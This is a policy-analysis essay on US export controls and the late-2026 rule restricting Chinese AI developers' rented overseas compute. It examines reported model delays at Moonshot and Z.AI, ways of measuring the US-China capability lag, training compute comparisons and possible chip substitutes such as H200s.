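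The companies that own the data centres bear the commercial cost first. Tan cites forecasts that the Southeast Asian market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and expects much of the new capacity to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Providers that lose these contracts will have to find other tenants, and all providers will spend more on checking customers. Nvidia argues that broad access to American chips keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. Supporters of controls answer that rented chips help Chinese companies catch up with American model developers and take their customers. Both effects can occur at once, because the same rental can benefit Nvidia and hurt OpenAI.

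Host governments also object to the rule, which requires companies on their soil to investigate customers for Washington and may reduce investment in their economies. Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in its export-control system. These threats may lead Malaysia to carry out inspections that BIS could never carry out itself. They could also make Malaysian officials less willing to share what they find, since evidence of evasion might bring penalties on their own country.

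Some analysts fear that the restrictions will help China's chip industry by giving Beijing another reason to replace American chips and by making Chinese ones more attractive to data centres abroad that want fewer conditions. Any effect on Beijing's policy would be hard to detect, because it was already pressing Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips and had responded coolly to the offer of H200s. Sales to data centres abroad are limited for now because Chinese companies have few AI chips to spare for export. The risk would increase if Chinese manufacturers overcame that shortage in the next five to seven years, when Tan expects the market for leased data centre space in Southeast Asia to grow 42% faster than in the rest of the world.

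## What Chinese developers say and do when computing power is short

How much losing chips slows a developer depends on what it was using them for, which outsiders can rarely see. Chinese executives have complained of shortages for years, but in November 2026 Tencent's president and people familiar with two other developers said which specific models might be late.

### Complaints since 2024

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was chip bans and had never been money. By then, DeepSeek already owned the H800s it would use to train V3 and R1. The shortage may have been real, but the company still had enough chips to train two very strong models.

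Chinese developers continued to complain about limited computing power as the industry grew. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee, in testimony titled *AI and the American Dream*, that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. A writer for Understanding AI concluded from a ten-day tour of Moonshot and other Chinese AI companies in spring 2026 that compute shortages were holding them back.

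Feith, who wants stricter controls, took the complaints and the smuggling as signs of "a policy that is biting". Both are good evidence that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get, but weaker evidence about the effect of US policy.

Some of China's chip shortage would have existed without US controls, because chips were scarce everywhere. The worldwide price of renting an Nvidia B300 rose by about 70% in the year to October 2026. Beijing also caused part of the shortage. Feith noted that China had not received any H200s by April 2026, months after President Trump agreed to allow sales, and thought this might reflect Chinese government resistance as much as American strictness.

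Executives also adapt what they say to their audience. Stressing a shortage can help a company win subsidies, sympathy or looser US rules, and gives it an excuse for a disappointing model. Investors prefer to hear that the company can cope, and Beijing that Chinese chips are good enough.

### Tencent's forecast

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, made the most specific statement from a named executive on 18 November 2026, the day before the remote-access rule took effect. He told investors on a call that Chinese companies had less advanced compute available overseas, whether they rented it or built it themselves. According to 郑's report on the call, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026), Lau expected this to affect training and said Tencent's next model might take longer.

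Lau was much more relaxed about inference. He thought Chinese chips could fully support it because Tencent's models run efficiently. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, had seen no harm to the cloud business and said Chinese chips were processing far more tokens than he would have imagined a year earlier.

Lau had good reason to reassure investors, so his admission about training deserves more weight than his confidence about inference. The admission was still a forecast, and he did not give a number of months. Tencent had released a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months in 2026, according to Ifeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). If the next one took three or four months, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the cause was a chip shortage or an ordinary engineering problem.

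Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports that Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate" and that both companies were turning to domestic suppliers. Tencent was not short of money, and its third-quarter capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Some of the increase went on higher equipment prices, which Lau expected to last through 2027.

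### Moonshot runs out of chips for its users

Moonshot turned away paying customers, which is better evidence of a shortage than any executive's complaint. It released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. On 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, blaming an unforeseen compute problem, and promised to reserve its existing capacity for current subscribers (钛媒体's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？*). DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes the strain to a rapid influx of users.

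The company had just finished training a very large model and was short of chips for inference. The pause shows that a developer with too few chips may restrict access first. It doesn't show that export controls were to blame, since American developers also ration access after a popular launch.

The shortage of computing power had not ended by October, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. 虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that subscribers paying 199 and 699 yuan a month complained of reaching their limits after a few complex tasks. One developer compared two 699-yuan accounts over 49 requests and calculated that the old plan had provided 1.94 times as much use as the new one. The test was small and may not represent other subscribers' experience.

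Moonshot had meanwhile cut its per-token prices for software developers by about a third. A company very short of chips would normally raise prices. Moonshot may have cut them because K3.1 Pro costs less to run than K3, or because it prefers customers who pay per token to subscribers who pay a flat fee however much they use.

Rising demand will make it harder to choose between serving users and training models. 虎嗅网 puts China's consumption at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times the level of December 2025. The commentary says that research and inference compete for the same chips at Moonshot, and that the company turned down business partnerships as early as 2024 because it lacked compute. Yet Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only three months after the subscription freeze. Up to that release, the shortage had mostly reduced what Moonshot could offer customers, and any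 effect on its training was much harder to see.

### Reuters on Moonshot and Z.AI

On 26 November 2026, a week after the US rule took effect, Reuters reported that the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) faced delays to their next large models. The version in The Business Times cites people familiar with the matter and includes both descriptions of events and predictions.

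| | Z.AI | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Already happened | GLM-5.5, planned for November, was not out | Safeguards against distillation had slowed its work |
| Forecast | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later | Twelve months or more between major releases, instead of six |
| Condition | The US rule limits its compute | It loses all overseas compute |

Two people told Reuters that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, had missed its planned date. One of them partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. At the time, Z.AI hoped to finish training the model and release it by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new compute restrictions could delay it into 2027.

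The rule is very unlikely to have caused the original delay. It was a week old when Reuters published its report, and data centres already serving Chinese customers had until February to get a licence. A model due in November should have been almost finished when the rule took effect. The rule could still slow the rest of the work if suppliers cut Z.AI off early or refuse to add capacity.

Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times larger. If that is right, a developer can partly make up for a delay to its biggest model by improving a smaller one.

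Moonshot has more to lose from the rule because it rents compute abroad for training. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing K3. *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (James, 2026) interprets Moonshot's own disclosures as pointing instead to the slower Nvidia chips made for export and to an unnamed alternative supplier. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used different chips for different stages.

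*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) predicts that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, would arrive around the middle of 2027, twelve months after K3, if the company lost all its overseas compute. On the usual schedule, K4 would be due in January 2027, so the predicted delay is about six months.

If every major model took the same amount of compute, and nothing else limited the pace, doubling the interval between models would mean that Moonshot had lost roughly half its compute. Estimates of the rented share for China as a whole range from 22% to 36%, so to lose half, Moonshot would have to rely on rentals more than most, which is plausible for a start-up. But the models are not the same size. Chen (2026) wrote in July, in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, that K4 would be significantly larger than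 K3 and that Moonshot was already looking for more Blackwells to train it. Without those extra chips, K4 might have missed January even if the rule had never existed.

The delay would grow if the longer interval became permanent. If Moonshot released one major model a year instead of two, K4 would be six months late, its successor a year late and the one after that eighteen months late. Moonshot might make up some of the loss by putting more improvements into each release. Its insiders still expect to train a model larger than K3, so the forecast is for delay rather than prevention.

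The forecast's condition may never be met. BIS can grant licences, and Moonshot can rent up to the threshold at any number of unconnected sites without a licence. The company has already dropped its $150 million Indonesian deal, the clearest single case of a developer losing compute because of the rule. It is looking for capacity in Europe and, according to Constantin, also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

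Reuters did not name its sources, so readers cannot tell how much those people knew or what they wanted. Someone at a company whose model is late might prefer to blame the US government. Constantin's article and much of Cornelißen's also draw on the Reuters report, so the dates are no more reliable for appearing in several outlets.

### Two causes at once

American developers' safeguards began to slow the Chinese companies before the government's rule could. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected to Moonshot of trying to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company then began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes the government and American AI companies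 clamping down at the same time.

This will make the rule's effect hard to measure. If K4 appears in July 2027, supporters may credit the rule with the whole delay, even if Moonshot spent some of those months finding new models to learn from.

Comparing Z.AI with Moonshot could help show whether the safeguards or the loss of rented chips matters more. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends more on foreign clouds. If both fall behind by similar amounts, the safeguards are the more likely explanation. If Moonshot falls much further behind, the loss of rented chips probably matters more. The comparison would be rough because the companies also differ in money, staff and luck. Z.AI must also still use some affected compute if its insider is right that the rule could delay GLM-5.5.

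### Data centres look for new customers

If Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips, the owners should have chips to spare. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing capacity, told Bloomberg that cloud companies in the Asia-Pacific region that had counted on Chinese customers now had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Jain declined to name any sellers or buyers in the interview, which The Business Times carried in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

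On Liquid Compute's index, the price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. This is weak evidence about the rule, because it had been in force for only five days and, by Jain's own account, prices had started to fall in October, after rising steadily from $4.55 a year earlier. Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than in November 2025.

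Many other things affect the price over a few weeks, such as a large new data centre opening or a big customer finishing a training run. The figures also come from one company, which would benefit from more trading in compute.

Other signs point to continued scarcity. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, and a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. If the server has the usual eight chips, the same money would rent eight B300s abroad for nearly seven years at the November price. A gap this large suggests that some buyers in China can't rent abroad, doubt they will be able to for long, or need to keep their data at home. But $3.4 million is the top of the range, and without earlier prices for comparison, we can't tell from it what the November rule changed.

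Southeast Asian data centre operators have reason to worry whatever the price index shows. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market for AI compute. Malaysia has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule, Stan reports. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool* reported that Nvidia had told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. Chinese customers keep the chips they already rent during a suspension, but they can't rent more, and Moonshot needs more for K4.

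If the spare capacity does go to American developers, the rule will widen the gap in compute by two chips for every one a Chinese developer loses. Rental prices after 17 February 2027, when the grace period ends, should be more informative than those from November. If Chinese customers are leaving, the price of renting B300s in Johor should fall relative to the price in Texas. A worldwide fall in prices could have many other causes.

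## Comparisons of Chinese and US models

If a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers, their models should trail American ones. They do, but estimates from 2026 put the lag at about one to eight months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test. It is harder to determine how much of the lag the export controls caused.

### How to compute a lag in months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to find the first US model that reached a Chinese model's score and count the time between them. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on 16 April, so Kimi was 204 days (nearly seven months) behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months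 since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Lags given in days are less precise than they look because the models' scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking's score runs from 143 to 147. If the true score were 147, the first US model to match it would be xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and the lag would be four months. If it were 143, the lag would be seven months or more.

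The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, smooths out the jumps between releases. It treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then plots each model's capability against its release date and draws a straight line through each country's successive best models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

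Both methods look backwards. How long Chinese developers will need to match today's best US model is closer to what policymakers mean by delay. That time will be longer than the backward-looking estimate if Chinese models are improving more slowly than US models did. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about five months behind in July. It projected that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. This projection extrapolates a trend and may already have been too pessimistic about China. By October, a Moonshot model had outscored Claude Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, though on a different index.

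### Lags measured in 2026

CAISI has found Chinese models behind US models in every general evaluation it has published since 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance. Two months later, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to that point, but still behind the leading US models.

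CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind US models. V4-Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. This six-month lag is shorter than the eight months CAISI found for V4-Pro, but the difference may be partly due to a change of tests. The GLM-5.2 evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4-Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. On the benchmarks CAISI gave both Chinese models, their scores were close except in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 did better.

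The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days if measured to 4 November, when Moonshot published the parameters, and 52 days if measured to 23 October, the date that *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives for the model's unveiling.

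| Chinese model | Measured by | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Calculated from Epoch AI | ECI | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | 16 benchmarks, some private | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 15 benchmarks, one or more private | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | ECI, own estimate | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
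| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 at release of parameters |

The three rows for Kimi K3 describe one model in one month. Most of the large apparent catch-up from CAISI's eight months to the lowest figure for 2026 comes from switching tests. SPAR Research (2026), a small project, likewise found that the measured gap between the two countries varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

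Following one evaluator over time is a fairer way to see a trend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. This suggests that the gap really narrowed, though apparently on cybersecurity tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI as finding a larger gap on long exercises, in which a model must chain many steps into a complete attack.

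### What biases the lag

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, either deliberately or accidentally, by training on web pages that contain the questions. V4-Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, but CAISI found the widest gaps on tests DeepSeek had left out. V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

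Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found a similar pattern when it revised its Intelligence Index in October, basing 60% of it on private questions or answers. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points under the old version, while Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 12 points under the new one (46 to 58).

This does not necessarily mean that Chinese developers cheat more. SPAR Research found that companies' self-reported scores were about 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. Old public tests also stop distinguishing good models from better ones, because all of them score above 90%. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks across several years. Artificial Analysis changed the tasks as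 well as their secrecy, so the wider gap it found could reflect harder science problems as much as unfamiliar ones. Chinese models may also generalise less well to unseen tasks, a possibility raised on the blog gleech.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls and might welcome evidence of a large gap between US and Chinese models. CAISI chose the benchmarks for its V4-Pro evaluation before seeing the results, which limits how much it could have influenced them.

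Measuring the lag on open-weight models alone can also make China look further behind than it is. Evaluators test these Chinese models most because they can run them on their own servers, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. Measuring the lag from the day the weights are released adds another week or two when customers could use the model earlier, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

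Counting unreleased models, however, would lengthen the American lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public did not get a model of that class until June. Measured from internal use, the lead at that point would be several months longer. Chinese developers also hold back unfinished models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the difference.

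Averages also hide differences between fields. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests in the new Artificial Analysis index, but only about half the leader's score on a test of scientific research. For a government worried about cyberattacks, cybersecurity results matter more than any general index. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in this field. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed US models.

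### Training compute in the two countries

The most systematic comparison of training compute, by Epoch AI, ends in January 2025. It fitted trend lines to the training compute of the ten largest language models at each point in time, inside and outside China. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At that pace, China would have needed about two years to match the largest training runs already completed elsewhere. A different statistical fit gave 3.5-fold annual growth for China and a lag of a year and a half.

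Epoch AI's capability data include estimates for individual models up to December 2025, each with a label for how much confidence it deserves.

| Model | Country | Released | Training FLOP | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
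| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |

Training compute estimates are best for the Chinese models, because their developers publish parameter and token counts. For most leading US models of late 2025, Epoch AI lists the compute as unknown. The US-to-China compute ratio therefore depends on which American model represents the frontier. Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, while GPT-5 took 4.4 times as much. If the figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max were each wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, GPT-5's ratio could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 40.

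A model's capability also corresponds poorly to its training compute. Kimi K2 Thinking came within about 2 points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute, and their confidence intervals overlap. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro used roughly 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 three years earlier.

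These figures leave out experiments. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies combined. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage in compute at 10 to 100 times (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*).

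### Whether the compute gap has grown faster than the capability gap

The compute gap between the largest training runs outside and inside China probably widened up to early 2025. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the ratio between them would have grown about 4.5-fold in three years, or 2.5-fold if only the single largest model at each point is counted. Over the same period, Chinese models stayed within 14 months of the frontier and were seven months behind on average. The evidence is too thin to say whether the gap in total compute, which includes experiments, also widened. The essay offers a weak guess that this overall gap has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too.

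If developers with a shrinking share of compute keep pace, they must be using compute more efficiently, getting help from the leading developers, or scoring well on tests that exaggerate their progress. Any of these would weaken the controls' effect on the frontier without eliminating it, because the same developers might have done even better with more chips.

The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in months or in ECI points. In early November 2025 the best Chinese models were about 5 points behind the American frontier, and Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November widened the gap to nearly 9. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. The lag in months was shorter than the earlier average of seven, but the gap in points was about the same as at the end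 of 2025. Chinese models and open-weight models aren't identical groups, and each score is uncertain by a few points. Still, a given number of points amounts to fewer months when the leaders improve faster, so a shrinking lag in months doesn't prove that China is catching up in capability. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap might be widening.

### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China's models with those its developers would have built without controls, which nobody can observe. Suppose Chinese models lag US models by seven months. If the lag would have been three months without controls, the controls added four. If it would have been seven anyway, they added nothing. If Chinese developers would have been ahead, the controls set them back by more than seven months.

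Developers that can buy any chip are a rough comparison for Chinese developers, and they also lag behind the frontier. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 with an ECI of 135, below the 139 that DeepSeek-R1 had reached in January. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Google's best model was 8 points behind the leader and Kimi was 12 behind. A lag of several months can therefore arise without export controls. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Amazon may not put its best people or largest cluster into a model it gives away.

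Comparing Chinese training compute before and after the first controls doesn't isolate their effect, because the trend changed before they existed. Epoch AI's trend line changes slope in October 2021, a year before the controls, and an alternative fit puts the change in April 2021. A change in late 2022 would also have been hard to attribute to the controls, since Nvidia could sell the nearly equivalent H800 chips to China for another year and companies kept using the ones they had after that.

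Jin and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American research papers is closer to a proper study design, but it doesn't measure the training of frontier models, so it can't show whether any model was delayed.

To measure the effect of the controls, a study would need to compare developers that the controls affected heavily with similar developers that they barely affected. If the first group's lag rose from five months to nine while the second group's rose from five to six, the estimated effect would be three months. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it assumes that both groups' lags would have changed by the same amount without the controls.

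That assumption is hard to defend here. The controls cover every company with headquarters in China, so the less affected ones are those that bought chips early, as High-Flyer did, or that can afford large rentals, and these companies differ in other ways that affect their models. Companies also learn from one another, so when DeepSeek publishes a method that saves compute, its better-supplied rivals use it too, and the difference between the groups shrinks even if the shortage was real. With perhaps half a dozen serious developers releasing a few major models a year, one lucky training run could dominate the result.

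### Other explanations for the lag

Lack of money could explain part of the gap between Chinese and US models, at least for start-ups. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, which was too little to buy a frontier cluster. But if money were the main limit, China's technology giants should be well ahead of its start-ups, and in late 2025 Qwen3-Max, from the giant Alibaba, had almost the same ECI score as Kimi K2 Thinking, from the start-up Moonshot. The effects of limited money and limited chips are also hard to separate, since investors may hesitate to fund a company that can't buy the hardware it needs.

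American companies can also outbid Chinese ones for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This probably helps the leading American companies, but Moonshot built Kimi K3 with about 300 employees, so a small team can get close to the frontier.

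A company that adopts a rival's discovery will lag behind it even if both have identical chips. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need time to train its own model. Epoch AI uses about three months as an illustrative figure. On that assumption, following a rival could account for close to half of a seven-month lag.

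Of the possible explanations, data has the least evidence for or against it. scaling01 lists it as an American advantage but does not measure it. A shortage of good data would also partly reflect a shortage of compute, because developers increasingly use models to write and check training examples.

### Explanations for why the lag is small

If Chinese developers have a tenth as much compute as American companies, a lag of only a few months also needs explaining. Better algorithms alone are unlikely to explain it, since American companies can copy them. Epoch AI argues that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

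Distillation helps developers that are behind but not the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. It also needs little text. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's ability to smaller models with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It works less well for smaller student models. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 80%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 73%, and a 7-billion-parameter one scored 56%.

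Some observers doubt that distillation can account for Kimi K3. The model topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model that outperforms the models it was distilled from on some task must have gained that ability partly by other means. But Kimi K3 could still have saved a great deal of compute by learning its other abilities through distillation, and its lead in coding is weak evidence of how well it does on other types of task.

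The remaining explanation for the small lag is the use of restricted chips, which matters most for judging policy. US officials say that Moonshot used both bought and rented Blackwell chips to help train its models. To the extent that such chips explain the lag, its small size reflects gaps in the controls and their enforcement, and doesn't show that chips are unimportant. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

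### What the lag says about remote access

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 gave critics of the controls their best example. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. The Decoder noted that days earlier SemiAnalysis had called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". It also quoted Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee, who argued that Western policy and investment rest on the single assumption that computing power determines capability.

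Supporters of the controls can cite CAISI's estimate that V4-Pro is eight months behind, Kimi K3's poor results in cybersecurity, and complaints from Chinese developers. Both sides' figures can be accurate, because a model can be weeks behind on popular coding tests and more than half a year behind on unfamiliar problems. The critics' evidence counts heavily against the claim that chip controls, as the United States enforced them up to mid-2026, kept Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier. It doesn't count against the claim that the controls caused some delay, but the supporters' evidence doesn't establish that claim.

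Developers trained all these models (including Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3) before the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so neither set of results tests a limit on renting. The lags show how far behind Chinese companies were when they could lawfully rent Blackwells in Malaysia. They can serve as a baseline for the new rule, but they don't show how much the rentals contributed.

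Comparing Chinese developers that rented chips with those that didn't does not yet show whether limits on cloud access hold China back. DeepSeek trained R1 on chips it owned, and the model was 130 days behind US models on Raschka's measure. Kimi K3, for which Moonshot reportedly rented some chips abroad, was 95 days behind. But the two models are eighteen months apart, and other things changed in that time, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to renting. Moonshot may also rent chips within China, which the US rule can't prevent. Epoch AI found that Chinese start-ups use domestic clouds such as Alibaba's and are building their own data centres.

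The first models that could show the rule's effect will probably appear in the second half of 2027. Its grace period ends on 17 February, and a three-month training run starting the next day would end in mid-May, with post-training and testing still to come. Evaluators will need to use the same tests before and after the grace period ends, because differences between indexes would hide a delay of a month or two.

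American open-weight developers may then be the most useful comparison group. They can buy any chip and, like the Chinese developers, are trying to keep up with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the leading American one. If that lead disappears during 2027 while the American developers stay about as far behind the closed models, the Chinese developers' loss of rented chips will be a plausible cause.

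## What could replace lost access to overseas data centres

Chinese developers could lose access to roughly a million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power that they rent overseas, including in Malaysia. Chinese chipmakers nominally produce about that much in a year, and another 600,000 Nvidia chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. But many of the Chinese chips are better suited to running models than training them, and Beijing has kept most of the Nvidia chips out.

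### Licensed H200s

The H200 is the best substitute because it has the same processor as the H100 and runs the software Chinese developers already use. After BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten received the maximum, they could buy a million H200s, enough to replace every chip that China is thought to rent abroad.

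Deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

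Beijing was by then the main obstacle to buying Nvidia's H200 chips, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That left the chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

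The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 80,000 H200s, and 600,000 would have cost $18 billion. Sales in earlier quarters are unlikely to explain the difference if deliveries were negligible until July. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales under other countries, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

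On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. Any large increase in the next few months would therefore have to come from the chips in Hong Kong.

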